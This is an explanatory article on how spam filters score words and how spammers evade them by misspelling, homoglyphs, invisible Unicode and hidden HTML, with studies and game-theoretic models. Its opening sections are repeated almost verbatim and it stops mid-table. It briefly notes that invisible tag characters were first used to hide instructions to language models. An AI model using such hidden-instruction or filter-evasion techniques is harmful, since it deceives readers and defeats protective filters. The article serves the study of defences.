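# Spam filtering under word obfuscation as a test case for adversarial machine learning

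## How does a word-based spam filter reach its verdict?

Spam is unsolicited bulk email, usually sent to advertise or to defraud. A spam filter is a program that separates it from legitimate mail, which the recipient wants. Many filters learn which words indicate spam from messages that people have sorted by hand. Spammers adapted by disguising those words and padding their messages with harmless words, and filters that had done well on older mail let the new messages through. Spam filtering thus became one of the first subjects of adversarial machine learning, the study of learning systems whose input comes partly from someone who wants them to fail.

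In the late 1990s the usual alternative to learning was a set of rules that users wrote themselves. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), objected that such rules need a skilled user and constant retuning as junk mail changes, and that they give a yes or no with no degree of confidence. Their filter instead learned from messages already sorted into junk and legitimate mail. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* (2000), pointed out that a message is spam because somebody mass-mailed it blindly, whatever its words are. A filter can go by the words only because spam tends to have its own style and topics, and spammers can change both.

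### From words to a score

The filter first cuts a message into tokens, pieces of text that it treats as single units and that are usually words. Each token in the filter's vocabulary is a feature, one measured property of the message. In the simplest version the feature is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it doesn't; other filters count occurrences. Either way word order disappears, which is why people call the result a bag of words. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, give a neat illustration. "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" is a sales pitch, and "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" is a warning, yet a filter that records only which words occur cannot tell them apart. (A filter that counts could, just barely: the warning has "you" twice.)

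Vocabularies vary widely in size. Sahami's group threw out words that appeared fewer than three times and kept the 500 features most informative about the class. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled and kept just under 290,000 features.

Every feature has a weight, the amount it adds to the message's spam score. Here is an invented filter with a vocabulary of five words and a threshold of 1.0:

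| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| order | +0.5 |
| cheap | +1.5 |
| pills | +2.0 |
| meeting | −1.2 |
| attached | −0.8 |

The filter blocks "Order cheap pills" because its word scores add up to 0.5 + 1.5 + 2.0 = 4.0, which is above the threshold. "Meeting attached" scores −2.0 and goes through. A word outside the vocabulary adds nothing to the score.

In a naive Bayes filter the weights come from counting. The program finds the share of spam messages in the training data that contain a given word, and the share of legitimate ones. Bayes' theorem then gives the odds that a new message is spam, provided one assumes that words occur independently of each other within each class. That assumption is the "naive" part. It turns the odds into a product, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

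log [P(spam | x) / P(legitimate | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

The first term on the right reflects how common spam is overall. Each of the others is the log-odds of one feature, positive if its value is more typical of spam and negative if it is more typical of legitimate mail. When features are 0 or 1, an absent word also contributes a term, so a word's weight is the difference between its term when present and its term when absent. Suppose 20% of spam and 2% of legitimate messages contain a word. Its presence adds log(0.20/0.02), or 2.3 in natural logarithms. Its absence adds log(0.80/0.98), about −0.2, so its weight is 2.5. The leftover constants can go into the threshold.

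The independence assumption is false. Words like "cheap" and "pills" appear together, but naive Bayes counts them as two separate pieces of evidence. Sahami and colleagues did not trust the resulting numbers as true probabilities, but found them good enough for setting a cutoff.

Logistic regression, which the text-classification literature often calls maximum entropy or maxent, has the same form and gets its weights differently. It looks for the set of weights that makes the training labels most probable given the words, adjusting all of them together, so "cheap" and "pills" can share the credit. A linear support vector machine (SVM) looks for the weights that leave the widest margin between the two classes. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, write the score of both as

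g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + w₀

and deliver a message when g(x) is below zero. The constant w₀ is just the threshold with its sign reversed, −1.0 in the example above.

All three methods produce a list of weights and a threshold, but the lists can look quite different. Lowd and Meek trained naive Bayes and maxent filters on the same mail, then rescaled the weights so that the median spam message each filter caught scored exactly 1 above its threshold. The most negative weight was −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in the maxent filter, so adding a single word could move the maxent filter's median message more than halfway to the threshold.

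Real filters are more complicated than this. SpamBayes, the open-source filter that Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) targeted in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, gives each token a spam score and combines the scores with a statistical test instead of adding weights. It also has two thresholds and labels a message "unsure" if its score falls between them. Many filters also use evidence beyond single words. When Sahami and colleagues used words alone, 97.1% of what their filter blocked was junk, and it caught 94.3% of the junk. When they added about 35 hand-picked phrases and 20 other properties, such as the type of domain the sender wrote from, the figures rose to 100% and 98.3%. The test set had only 251 messages, so I would trust the direction of the change but not the exact percentages.

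## How does a word-based spam filter reach its verdict?

Spam is unsolicited bulk email, usually sent to advertise or to defraud. A spam filter separates it from legitimate mail, which the recipient wants. Many filters learn which words indicate spam from messages that people have sorted by hand. Spammers responded by disguising these words and padding their messages with harmless ones, and filters that had done well on older mail let the new messages through. Spam filtering thus became one of the first subjects of adversarial machine learning, the study of learning systems whose input comes partly from someone who wants them to fail.

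In the late 1990s, the usual alternative to a filter that learned was a set of rules that users wrote themselves. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues argued in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998) that such rules need a skilled user and constant retuning as junk mail changes, and that they give a yes or no with no degree of confidence. Their own filter learned from sorted messages. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues pointed out in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* (2000) that a message is spam because it was mass-mailed blindly, whatever its words are, so it is a little surprising that a filter can recognize spam by its words. This works only because spam tends to have its own style and topics, and a spammer can change both.

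### From words to a score

The filter first cuts a message into tokens, pieces of text that it treats as single units and that are usually words. Each token in the filter's vocabulary is a feature, one measured property of the message. In the simplest version the feature is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it doesn't; other filters count occurrences. Either way word order disappears, which is why people call the result a bag of words. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, give a neat illustration. "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" is a sales pitch, and "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" is a warning, yet a filter that records only which words occur cannot tell them apart. (A filter that counts could, just barely: the warning has "you" twice.)

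Vocabularies vary widely in size. Sahami and colleagues discarded words that appeared fewer than three times and kept the 500 features most informative about the class. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), trained on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users and kept just under 290,000 features.

Every feature has a weight, the amount it adds to the message's spam score. Here is an invented filter with a vocabulary of five words and a threshold of 1.0:

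| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| order | +0.5 |
| cheap | +1.5 |
| pills | +2.0 |
| meeting | −1.2 |
| attached | −0.8 |

"Order cheap pills" scores 0.5 + 1.5 + 2.0 = 4.0, which is above the threshold, so the filter blocks it. "Meeting attached" scores −2.0, so the filter lets it through. A word outside the vocabulary adds nothing to the score.

In a naive Bayes filter the weights come from counting. The program finds the share of spam messages in the training data that contain a given word, and the share of legitimate ones. Bayes' theorem then gives the odds that a new message is spam, provided one assumes that words occur independently of each other within each class. That assumption is the "naive" part. It turns the odds into a product, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

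log [P(spam | x) / P(legitimate | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

The first term on the right reflects how common spam is overall. Each of the others is the log-odds of one feature, positive if its value is more typical of spam and negative if it is more typical of legitimate mail. When features are 0 or 1, an absent word also contributes a term, so a word's weight is the difference between its two possible terms. Suppose 20% of spam and 2% of legitimate messages contain some word. Its presence adds log(0.20/0.02), or 2.3 in natural logarithms. Its absence adds log(0.80/0.98), about −0.2. The weight is therefore about 2.5. The leftover constants can be included in the threshold.

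The independence assumption is false. "Cheap" and "pills" often appear together, but naive Bayes counts them as separate pieces of evidence. Sahami and colleagues doubted that the resulting probabilities were accurate, though they found them good enough for setting a cutoff.

Logistic regression, which the text-classification literature often calls maximum entropy or maxent, has the same form and gets its weights differently. It looks for the set of weights that makes the training labels most probable given the words, adjusting all of them together, so "cheap" and "pills" can share the credit. A linear support vector machine (SVM) looks for the weights that leave the widest margin between the two classes. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, write the score of both as

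g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + w₀

and deliver a message when g(x) is below zero. The constant w₀ is just the threshold with its sign reversed, −1.0 in the example above.

All three methods produce a list of weights and a threshold, but the weights can differ considerably. Lowd and Meek trained naive Bayes and maxent filters on the same mail, then rescaled each filter's weights so that the median spam message it caught scored exactly 1 above its threshold. The most negative weight was −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in the maxent filter, so a single word could move the maxent filter's median message more than half of the way to the threshold.

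Real filters are more complicated than this. SpamBayes, the open-source filter that *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) uses as a target, gives each token a spam score and combines the scores with a statistical test instead of adding up weights. It also has two thresholds, so it can label a message "unsure". Filters can also use evidence beyond single words. When Sahami and colleagues used words alone, 97.1% of what their filter blocked was junk, and it caught 94.3% of the junk. Adding about 35 hand-picked phrases and 20 other properties, such as the sender's domain type, raised these figures to 100% and 98.3%. The test set had only 251 messages, so the direction of the change is more informative than the exact percentages.

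### Two errors with different prices

A false positive is a legitimate message that the filter marks as spam, and a false negative is a spam message that it lets through. The five-word filter makes both mistakes. It blocks "Cheap order attached", a message from a colleague in purchasing that scores 1.2, and delivers "Order watches", a spam message that scores 0.5. Raising the threshold to 2.0 would let the colleague's message through, but it would also let through "cheap watches", which scores 1.5 and is blocked at the current threshold.

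The two errors are rarely equally harmful. Deleting a spam message takes a second, while the recipient of a wrongly blocked message may never learn that it existed. Sahami and colleagues therefore blocked a message only if its probability of being spam exceeded 99.9%. Androutsopoulos and colleagues made this reasoning explicit. If a false positive is λ times as harmful as a false negative, the filter should block a message when its odds of being spam exceed λ, or equivalently when its probability of being spam exceeds λ/(1+λ). A cutoff of 99.9% corresponds to λ = 999.

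The right value of λ depends on what the filter does with blocked mail. A value of 999 suits a filter that deletes messages outright. If the filter instead returns the message and asks the sender to try a private address, λ = 9 seemed reasonable to them, and even λ = 1 if the recipient doesn't mind giving senders extra work. They tested all three values on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list mixed with 481 spam messages. At λ = 9, the best version of the filter cut the total error, weighted by λ, to about a quarter of what it would be with no filter. At λ = 999, blocking one legitimate message counts as a worse error than letting through all 481 spam messages, and the filter beat having no filter only when it used exactly 300 words and reduced each to its base form. They concluded that naive Bayes was not viable for a filter that deletes what it blocks.

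The threshold trades false positives against missed spam, so a fair comparison of two filters has to hold one of those error rates fixed. Lowd and Meek set the false positive rate at 10% and found that maxent let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes. A 10% false positive rate would be intolerable in a real inbox, but they attributed part of it to volunteers who had mislabelled their mail.

### Mail that changes in response to the filter

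All of these figures depend on the assumption, called stationarity, that the mail a filter meets in use comes from the same statistical distribution as the mail it learned from. Cross-validation, the ordinary test, builds in this assumption because it splits one collection into parts and trains on some of them to predict the rest, so the test mail always resembles the training mail. Testing on mail that arrived later, as Sahami and colleagues did, is better because it catches the slow drift of topics and products. But it reveals little about how the filter will handle senders who rewrite blocked messages. Legitimate correspondents have no reason to do this, so the change is mostly in the spam. In the attack that Biggio and colleagues simulate on spam filters, every spam message in the test set changes while the legitimate mail stays as it was.

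A spammer can break the assumption in two ways. One is evasion, which means changing a message after training so that the filter misclassifies it. In the formula, x changes and the weights stay the same. Suppose the spammer misspells "pills" or breaks it up, for example, so that it no longer matches the vocabulary. The score for "Order cheap pills" drops from 4.0 to 2.0, which is still too high to get through. Disguising "cheap" as well lowers the score to 0.5, and the filter delivers the message.

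Poisoning means corrupting the data the filter learns from, which changes its weights. The two watch messages illustrate such an attack. The spammer first sends the harmless warning, the filter trains on it as legitimate mail, and the spammer then sends the sales pitch, which has the same words. Barreno and colleagues call such attacks causative and call evasion exploratory. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the terms poisoning and evasion.

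Huang and colleagues doubted that the watch trick would work on a personal filter, because it is hard to get users to label spam as legitimate. They thought webmail was different, because some of its users are malicious. So they poisoned SpamBayes with messages that contained a large part of the dictionary and that a user would correctly label as spam. Once the filter retrained, it gave ordinary words higher spam scores and began filtering out legitimate mail, which might lead the user to switch it off. The scores of rare words were the easiest to raise, because few legitimate messages in the training data contained them.

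They also found a defence, which trains the filter with and without each suspect message and discards any message that makes accuracy substantially worse. It rejected all the dictionary messages. When there was no attack, though, the filter with this defence correctly classified 95% of legitimate messages, down from 98%, and 87% of spam, up from 80%. The drop for legitimate mail is a real drawback, given the harm that false positives do.

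Adding innocent words to a spam message to get it delivered is evasion, and it becomes poisoning only if the filter later trains on the message. Bhowmick and Hazarika (2016), in *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering*, include this practice under "Bayesian poisoning". According to Huang and colleagues, most of what spammers were known to do to deployed filters was evasion.

### What the attacker knows

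How well either attack works depends on what the spammer knows about the filter. Biggio and colleagues assume the most knowledge, a white-box attack in which the spammer has the vocabulary, every weight and the threshold. Against a linear filter, the spammer ranks words by the size of their weights, ignoring the sign, then removes the heaviest spam words and adds the heaviest legitimate ones until reaching the limit on changes. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes such knowledge as less feasible in real life. The main reason for studying white-box attacks anyway, according to NIST, is to test a system against the worst case.

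An attacker with partial knowledge might know which features the filter uses and what kind of algorithm trained it, but not have the training mail or the weights. *Wild Patterns* (2017) explains that such an attacker can gather similar data, train a substitute filter on it and use that filter to estimate the weights.

Others have to experiment. In what Lowd and Meek call an active attack, the spammer has an account behind the filter and sends it queries, test messages that each show only whether the filter blocks them. A query has to be an actual email because, as Huang and colleagues note, nobody can give the filter a list of feature values directly. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million messages delivered, but thought even 10,000 might be too many against a filter that guards 1,000 accounts. A passive attacker gets no feedback and can only guess which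 words look legitimate, for instance from news articles.

To decide which of these attackers a designer should plan for, Huang and colleagues apply the rule from cryptography that security should not rest on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. They would assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, which was public anyway for SpamBayes, but knows less about the users' mail. A filter that survives a white-box attack should also survive a spammer who can make the same changes but has to guess, though one that fails the white-box test may still do well enough against guesswork.

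Researchers test attacks and defences on collections of real email and on MNIST, a standard dataset of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. The digits are useful because a linear classifier adds up pixels just as it adds up words, so setting a pixel to zero removes its contribution to the score, as disguising a word does.

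## How do spammers alter words so that people can read them and filters cannot?

A word-based filter looks up each token in its vocabulary, and only an exact match counts. The five-word filter's vocabulary is "order", "cheap", "pills", "meeting" and "attached". It turns "Order cheap pills" into the feature vector (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), a list with one number for each vocabulary word. If the spammer writes "p1lls" instead, the vector becomes (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), which scores 2.0, still above the threshold of 1.0. Disguising "cheap" as well gives (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which scores 0.5 and is below the threshold.

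No other pair of words would have worked. Disguising "order" and "pills" leaves 1.5, and disguising "order" and "cheap" leaves 2.0. The spammer also has to disguise every occurrence of each word. If a message contains "pills" twice and the spammer alters only one, the vector for a filter with 0-or-1 features does not change, while a filter that counts occurrences loses half of the word's contribution.

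Spammers use all the disguises below to turn a 1 into a 0. The disguises differ in what the reader sees and in the tokens that replace the word.

| Alteration | What the reader sees | What the filter gets instead of "pills" |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling or swapped character | p1lls | one token outside the vocabulary |
| Splitting with punctuation or spaces | p-i-l-l-s | one unknown token, or several short ones |
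| Homoglyph | pills | one unknown token |
| Invisible character | pills | one unknown token, or fragments such as "pi" and "lls" |
| Hidden HTML text | pills | fragments mixed with the hidden text |
| Synonym | tablets | a real word with a weight of its own |

### Disguises in plain sight

A misspelled word, or one with "1" for "i" or "@" for "a", reaches the filter as a single token that is rare or new. Readers notice the change but can usually still read the word.

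Splitting words with punctuation has a less predictable effect. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2003), gives "v.ia.g.ra" and "100% Mo|ney Back Guaran|tee!" as typical of the spam of the time. The result depends on the filter's tokenizer, the part of the program that cuts text into tokens. If the tokenizer allows full stops inside words, "v.ia.g.ra" is one unknown token. If it cuts at every punctuation mark, the filter gets "v", "ia", "g" and "ra". In both cases the feature for the whole word is 0. The fragments may have their own weights, though, and the spammer has little control over them. "Password" splits into two ordinary words, but other words split into fragments that appear mainly in spam. Bhowmick and Hazarika class such splitting as a tokenization attack, because it interferes with the features before the classifier runs.

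### Disguises the reader cannot see

A homoglyph is a character that looks like another but has a different code. The Cyrillic alphabet has a letter that looks just like the Latin "a", so a spammer can replace the "a" in "cheap" with it without any visible change. The filter compares codes, so it treats the result as a different word.

Spammers also break up words with invisible characters. One is the zero-width space, which marks a place where a line may break. *Too salty to handle*, a 2025 report by Cisco's security researchers at Talos, shows a phishing email (one that tries to trick people into handing over passwords or money) with such characters between the letters of the brand name Norton LifeLock. A newer variant uses the tag characters of Unicode, the standard that gives every character its code. These are invisible counterparts of ordinary letters, digits and punctuation. People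 had already used them to hide instructions to language models in innocent-looking text, and *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes spammers using them to break up words. In an example from The Indian Express' *What is ASCII smuggling, and how is it helping spammers bypass AI* (2026), the recipient reads "funding" and the filter gets "fun" and "ding".

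Spammers can also hide characters in formatted email, because its source is HTML, the markup language of web pages, and much of that source never appears on the screen. Spammers have put comments and meaningless tags in the middle of words. A filter can rejoin these words by stripping out all markup before it tokenizes, but this fails if the spammer has inserted text and set its size to zero, because that text remains after the markup is removed. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) describes messages in which the recipient reads "Your password expired" while the source has random text between "pass" and "word".

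Some spammers have hidden whole words between the words of a sentence. This makes almost no difference to a bag-of-words filter, because "cheap" and "pills" are still in the message and their features are still 1. The trick can only work against features that span several words, such as the hand-picked phrases that Sahami and colleagues added to their filter.

A spammer can also change how the text is encoded. HTML allows a letter to appear as a numeric code, which the mail program turns back into the letter. Base64, a standard way to write any data with plain characters, can encode the entire text. A filter that skips the decoding step gets none of the original words. Sending the text as a picture hides the words even from a filter that decodes. The five-word filter would get (0, 0, 0, 0, 0), compute a score of zero, and deliver the message.

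### Replacing the word altogether

A synonym avoids odd spellings but usually lowers the score less than they do. The five-word filter has no weights for "inexpensive" or "tablets", so "Order inexpensive tablets" scores only 0.5. A realistic vocabulary would include both words. If their weights were +0.3 and +0.6, the message would score 1.4 and still be blocked.

Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues, in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters* (2007), tested whether a program could make such replacements automatically. The program first had to identify suspicious words, so they trained SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, on about 18,000 spam and 12,000 legitimate messages and took each word's spam probability from it. This probability is the word's frequency in spam divided by the sum of its frequencies in spam and in legitimate mail. A word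 with a probability of 60% is one and a half times as frequent in spam as in legitimate mail, and a word with a probability of 80% is four times as frequent.

For every word with a spam probability above a chosen cutoff, the program identified the part of speech and, where it could, the meaning that fit the context. It then searched WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, for synonyms and slightly broader terms with a lower spam probability. It chose either the one with the lowest probability or one at random. In one version of the test, if a word had a spam probability above 95% and no better synonym, the program replaced a letter with a lookalike.

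The test material was 100 spam messages from May 2007, chosen at random from a public archive. The researchers removed the headers except for the subject line, converted the messages to plain text and corrected by hand any words that the original spammers had disguised. They then ran the messages through SpamAssassin and DSPAM, another open-source filter, and sent them to a new Gmail account. These are the numbers that got through:

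| Version of the 100 messages | SpamAssassin | DSPAM | Gmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No words replaced | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Words above 80% replaced | 30 | 46 | 22 |
| Words above 60% replaced | 31 | 53 | 23 |
| Words above 60% replaced, synonym chosen at random | 32 | 54 | 21 |
| Words above 60% replaced, some letters swapped | 32 | 56 | 23 |

The attack more than doubled the number of messages that DSPAM delivered. The gains against the other two filters were much smaller, and with 100 messages a difference of six or eight could be partly luck. DSPAM relies mostly on words, whereas SpamAssassin adds up points from many tests and blocks a message at 5. Many of the messages contained links on a blocklist, and a single link could add more than 10 points regardless of the text. The attack worked against the part of SpamAssassin that scores words, but other evidence made up for it. That part gave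 30% of the messages its highest spam score before the replacement and only 2% afterwards.

Swapping letters got at most three more messages past any filter, and Karlberger and colleagues conclude that filters are quite robust to simple character substitution. But their program swapped letters only in the few words that were extremely suspicious and had no usable synonym, so the experiment is weak evidence of how filters handle spam in which most of the suspicious words are disguised.

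Altering suspicious words works only if the spammer's guess about which words are suspicious also holds for other people's filters. Three archives of spam from 2006 provide indirect evidence that it does. On average, about 80 of the 100 most frequent tokens in one month were also among the 100 most frequent in another. Much of the vocabulary of spam was therefore stable enough for a filter trained by the spammer to be a useful guide to other people's filters.

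### What limits the spammer

The altered message still has to persuade its reader, and automatic synonyms often make that harder. WordNet's suggestions included "nexus" for "link", "locomote" for "go" and "stymie" for "embarrass", and in one diet advertisement "weight loss" became "weight passing". At the 60% cutoff, the program tried to replace an average of 36 words per message and found no synonym for 23% of them. Brand names such as Viagra are the worst case because they have no synonyms. Karlberger and colleagues suggest that a spammer could generate several versions and have a person pick the ones that sound natural, which gives up some of the benefit of automation.

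Visible disguises have a similar drawback. Readers can understand "V.ia.g.ra", but they can also see that the sender has something to hide. This matters more for phishing than for open advertising, because a message supposedly from a bank has to look as if a bank wrote it. Invisible characters and hidden text avoid this problem, which is probably much of the reason spammers use them.

The other limit is that a disguise stops being useful once filters learn it. After users have marked enough messages containing "p1lls" as spam, it becomes a feature like any other. Suppose it comes to appear in 1% of spam and 0.01% of legitimate messages, which gives it a naive Bayes weight of about 4.6. If the five-word filter added it with that weight, "Order ch3ap p1lls" would score 5.1, compared with 4.0 for the undisguised message. "P1lls" is stronger evidence of spam than "pills" because people do write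 "pills" in legitimate mail but almost never write "p1lls" there.

The spammer can respond by varying the disguise. Karlberger and colleagues chose synonyms at random for this reason, which gave an average of 992 versions of each message and reduced the number delivered only slightly. However, they had switched off SpamAssassin's learning during the test, so the experiment doesn't show how long the variety would have helped. Synonyms should keep working longer than misspellings, because a filter that learns to treat "tablets" as a sign of spam will start to misclassify mail from pharmacists.

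Filters can also learn to recognize the method of disguise instead of the particular word. Fawcett reports that some filters removed stray punctuation and bogus tags before scanning and counted their presence as further evidence of spam. This is harder with hidden text, because legitimate mail contains it too. Newsletters often include one layout for phones and another for computers, and hide whichever the reader doesn't need.

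Spammers give up some tricks but keep using others that filters can detect. Pu and Webb studied over 1.4 million spam messages from 2003 to 2006 and found that construction techniques changed slowly, over several months. In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman repeated the study on 169,274 spam messages collected over five years and formally defined two of the earlier study's patterns: extinction, in which a technique disappears, and co-existence, in which it persists alongside the filters that catch it.

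### How common are the disguises?

The available counts come from very different samples, so they are poor evidence of a trend. In 2003, Fawcett called fragments such as "v.ia.g.ra" common but didn't count them. Virus Bulletin's *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (2006) reported that filters easily recognized disguised text and that spammers were moving to pictures. According to its figures from the email security company IronPort, image spam rose from 1% of all spam in June 2005 to 16% in June 2006.

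Betts, Biddle and colleagues (2024) made the most careful count of hidden disguises, reported in *Exploring Content Concealment in Email*. They used about 8.3 million messages from 2003 to 2018, taken from an archive of spam sent to honeypots, which are addresses that exist only to attract spam. For each candidate message, they compared the words in the source, extracted without markup as a filter might do, with the words that a text-recognition program read from a screenshot. Words found only in the source might be hidden, so a person then checked each case.

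Of the 984 emails in the final sample, 370 had concealed content. In 186 of these, the sender had broken up words with hidden characters. For example, a mortgage offer from 2004 had letters one pixel high inside the word "dear". In 23, the sender had inserted whole hidden words, a method that did not appear after 2011. The largest group, 214 emails, had hidden paragraphs, which add harmless words rather than disguise the words typical of spam. Some emails used more than one method.

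Disrupted words appeared in 19% of the sample, but that is not the rate for spam in general. The researchers excluded the roughly 60% of the archive that had no HTML to display, and so no way to hide text, as well as messages that were not in English or that loaded external images. They then sampled up to 13 emails from the remaining 1.2 million for each combination of year, length and degree of difference between the two word lists. This helps find many kinds of concealment, but it heavily overrepresents unusual messages. The method also misses visible disguises such as "p1lls", which are the same in the source and on the screen.

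In *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied 386 phishing emails that people had reported to the French service Signal Spam in 2024. Analysts inspected both the source and the displayed version of each email.

| Technique | Emails | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Text in an image | 181 | 47.01% |
| Base64 encoding | 120 | 31.17% |
| Meaningful invisible text | 59 | 15.32% |
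| Long invisible random strings | 58 | 15.06% |
| Words split by HTML tags | 16 | 4.16% |
| Homoglyphs | 1 | 0.26% |

Dalmiere and colleagues chose the sample size to give a margin of error of five percentage points. That calculation assumes a random sample, but this one contains messages that people noticed and reported, so it may well over-represent the ones that filters missed. The single homoglyph email is also weak evidence that the trick is rare everywhere. *BitAbuse* (2025) is a dataset of visually altered text built from phishing emails reported to a site about bitcoin fraud.

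They also ran the emails through SpamAssassin and estimated how each technique related to the score, holding the others constant. Emails with Base64 scored about 1.9 points lower than those without it, and emails with badly broken HTML scored about 2.2 points higher. The estimate for words split by tags was close to zero, but with only 16 such emails, the true difference could be anywhere from 1.4 points lower to 1.7 points higher. These are associations in one configuration of one filter, and they don't establish that Base64 got any message delivered.

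Companies that filter mail see far more of it, though they publish less about how they count. Cisco Talos searched about a month of mail from the summer of 2025 for common ways of hiding content and found them much more often in spam than in legitimate messages. Customers had reclassified this mail, so it consists largely of cases in which they disagreed with the filter. Barracuda counted more than a million phishing emails with hidden text between April and July 2026, all offering gift cards, points and similar rewards. It doesn't say how many used the hidden text to split words and how many used it only as padding.

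Microsoft reported the largest count of split words. Its filter had been detecting about 21,000 messages a day with invisible tag characters, and on 9 February 2026 this jumped to more than 1.3 million. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'invisible' Unicode characters to sneak phishing lures into emails* reports a peak above 2.3 million a day, while The Indian Express reports 2.5 million. Most of this seems to have been a single operation. Almost 150 sender domains, all with finance-related names, accounted for 96% of the flagged mail, and the volume fell sharply in mid-May. According to Techno-Science's *These invisible characters fool some anti-phishing filters*, Microsoft said that its other detection methods had caught more than 99% of the messages. At the peak, the remaining 1% could have been as many as 23,000 messages a day.

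## Why did spam become a standard case for adversarial machine learning?

By 2004 spammers had been adapting to filters for years, and each new trick meant somebody had to rebuild the filter by hand. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tried to automate part of that work. They described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, worked out the spammer's best move against an ordinary naive Bayes filter, and designed a filter to counter it. They did not expect the automation ever to be complete, because adversaries are resourceful and unpredictable.

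*Wild Patterns* dates the field of adversarial machine learning to this paper, disputing the common belief that it began in 2014, after researchers found that deep neural networks misclassify images with changes too small to notice. NIST traces the field further back, to 1988 work by Kearns and Li, but also lists the spam papers among the earliest known evasion attacks. Researchers kept using the example, and *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) describes spam filtering as one of the most common applications in the field.

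### What made spam a good test

Dalvi and colleagues saw the same problem in email spam, credit card fraud, computer intrusion, counter-terrorism and websites that manipulate their search rankings. They chose spam for their experiments because it mattered in practice, spammers changed their methods quickly, and data was easy to get. Their mathematics was also based on naive Bayes, which was already the usual spam filter.

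The availability of data probably mattered most for what followed. Fawcett, whose article had proposed spam as a challenge problem the year before, knew of no public dataset of real fraudulent transactions. Companies keep those records to themselves. But anyone can collect spam by opening an email address, advertising it and waiting, though Fawcett pointed out that legitimate mail is much harder to share because it is private. He called his motive selfish, because he wanted researchers to study spam for the benefit of data mining and wasn't sure that spam filtering would gain much in return.

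Dalvi and colleagues admitted that spam could not test one part of their theory. The theory assigns a cost to measuring each feature, so that a classifier can skip measurements that aren't worth making, but the cost of checking whether an email contains a word is almost zero. In counter-terrorism, by contrast, a single measurement may need expensive equipment and many staff, and may intrude on people's privacy.

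Spam also clearly shows how an adversary differs from ordinary drift. Fawcett found that "christmas" became frequent in spam late in the year, and that in April 2003 spammers flooded inboxes with offers of playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men. Both changes would have happened whatever filters people used. But spammers wrote "V.ia.g.ra" because filters treated "viagra" as a sign of spam. Methods for handling drift allow for data that changes over time but, as Dalvi and colleagues note, not for changes that depend on the classifier. A filter that only follows drift therefore always lags behind the spammer's latest change.

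### The game and its payoffs

The spammer starts with a message x and may change it to A(x), while legitimate mail stays as it is. The filter gives a verdict C on whatever arrives. Each side wants to maximize its expected utility, the average payoff over all messages, weighted by how likely they are:

Filter: Σ P(x, y) [U_C(C(A(x)), y) − Σ Vᵢ]

Spammer: Σ P(x, y) [U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

Here y is the true class of the message, U_C and U_A are the payoffs from the verdict, Vᵢ is the cost of measuring feature i, and W is the total cost of the spammer's changes, summed over the changed features. In the spam experiments, Vᵢ is zero and the payoffs are as follows.

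| Outcome | Filter's payoff | Spammer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Spam blocked | 1 | 0 |
| Spam delivered | −1 | 20 |
| Legitimate message delivered | 1 | 0 |
| Legitimate message blocked | −10, −100 or −1,000 | 0 |

At the mildest penalty, a false positive scores 11 units less than a correct classification and a false negative scores 2 less, so λ, the relative harm of a false positive, is 5.5. At the harshest penalty, λ is 500.5.

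Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by departing alone. Dalvi and colleagues state that if every change to a message either costs one unit or is impossible, an equilibrium always exists and a program can find it reasonably fast. But the calculation requires the exact probability of every possible message, which neither side has. With more general costs, the number of strategies becomes unmanageable. A vocabulary of five words allows 32 feature vectors, and since a filter can block or deliver each one, there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible filters.

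"Adversarial Classification" (2004) objected that an equilibrium assumes a perfect opponent, which real spammers are not, and studied a short sequence of moves instead. The designer trains a naive Bayes filter on unaltered mail, the spammer finds the best response to that filter, and the designer then builds the best filter against that response.

### Minimum-cost camouflage

The spammer's best response is to find the cheapest altered version of a message that the filter accepts, which Dalvi and colleagues call the minimum-cost camouflage. If that version costs less than a delivered message is worth, the spammer sends it. Otherwise the spammer leaves the message unchanged.

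"Order cheap pills" scores 4.0 in the five-word filter from the earlier examples, and the threshold is 1.0, so the spammer has to lower the score by 3.0. These are the changes that help:

| Change | Lowers the score by | Cost if all changes cost 1 | Cost if disguises cost 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
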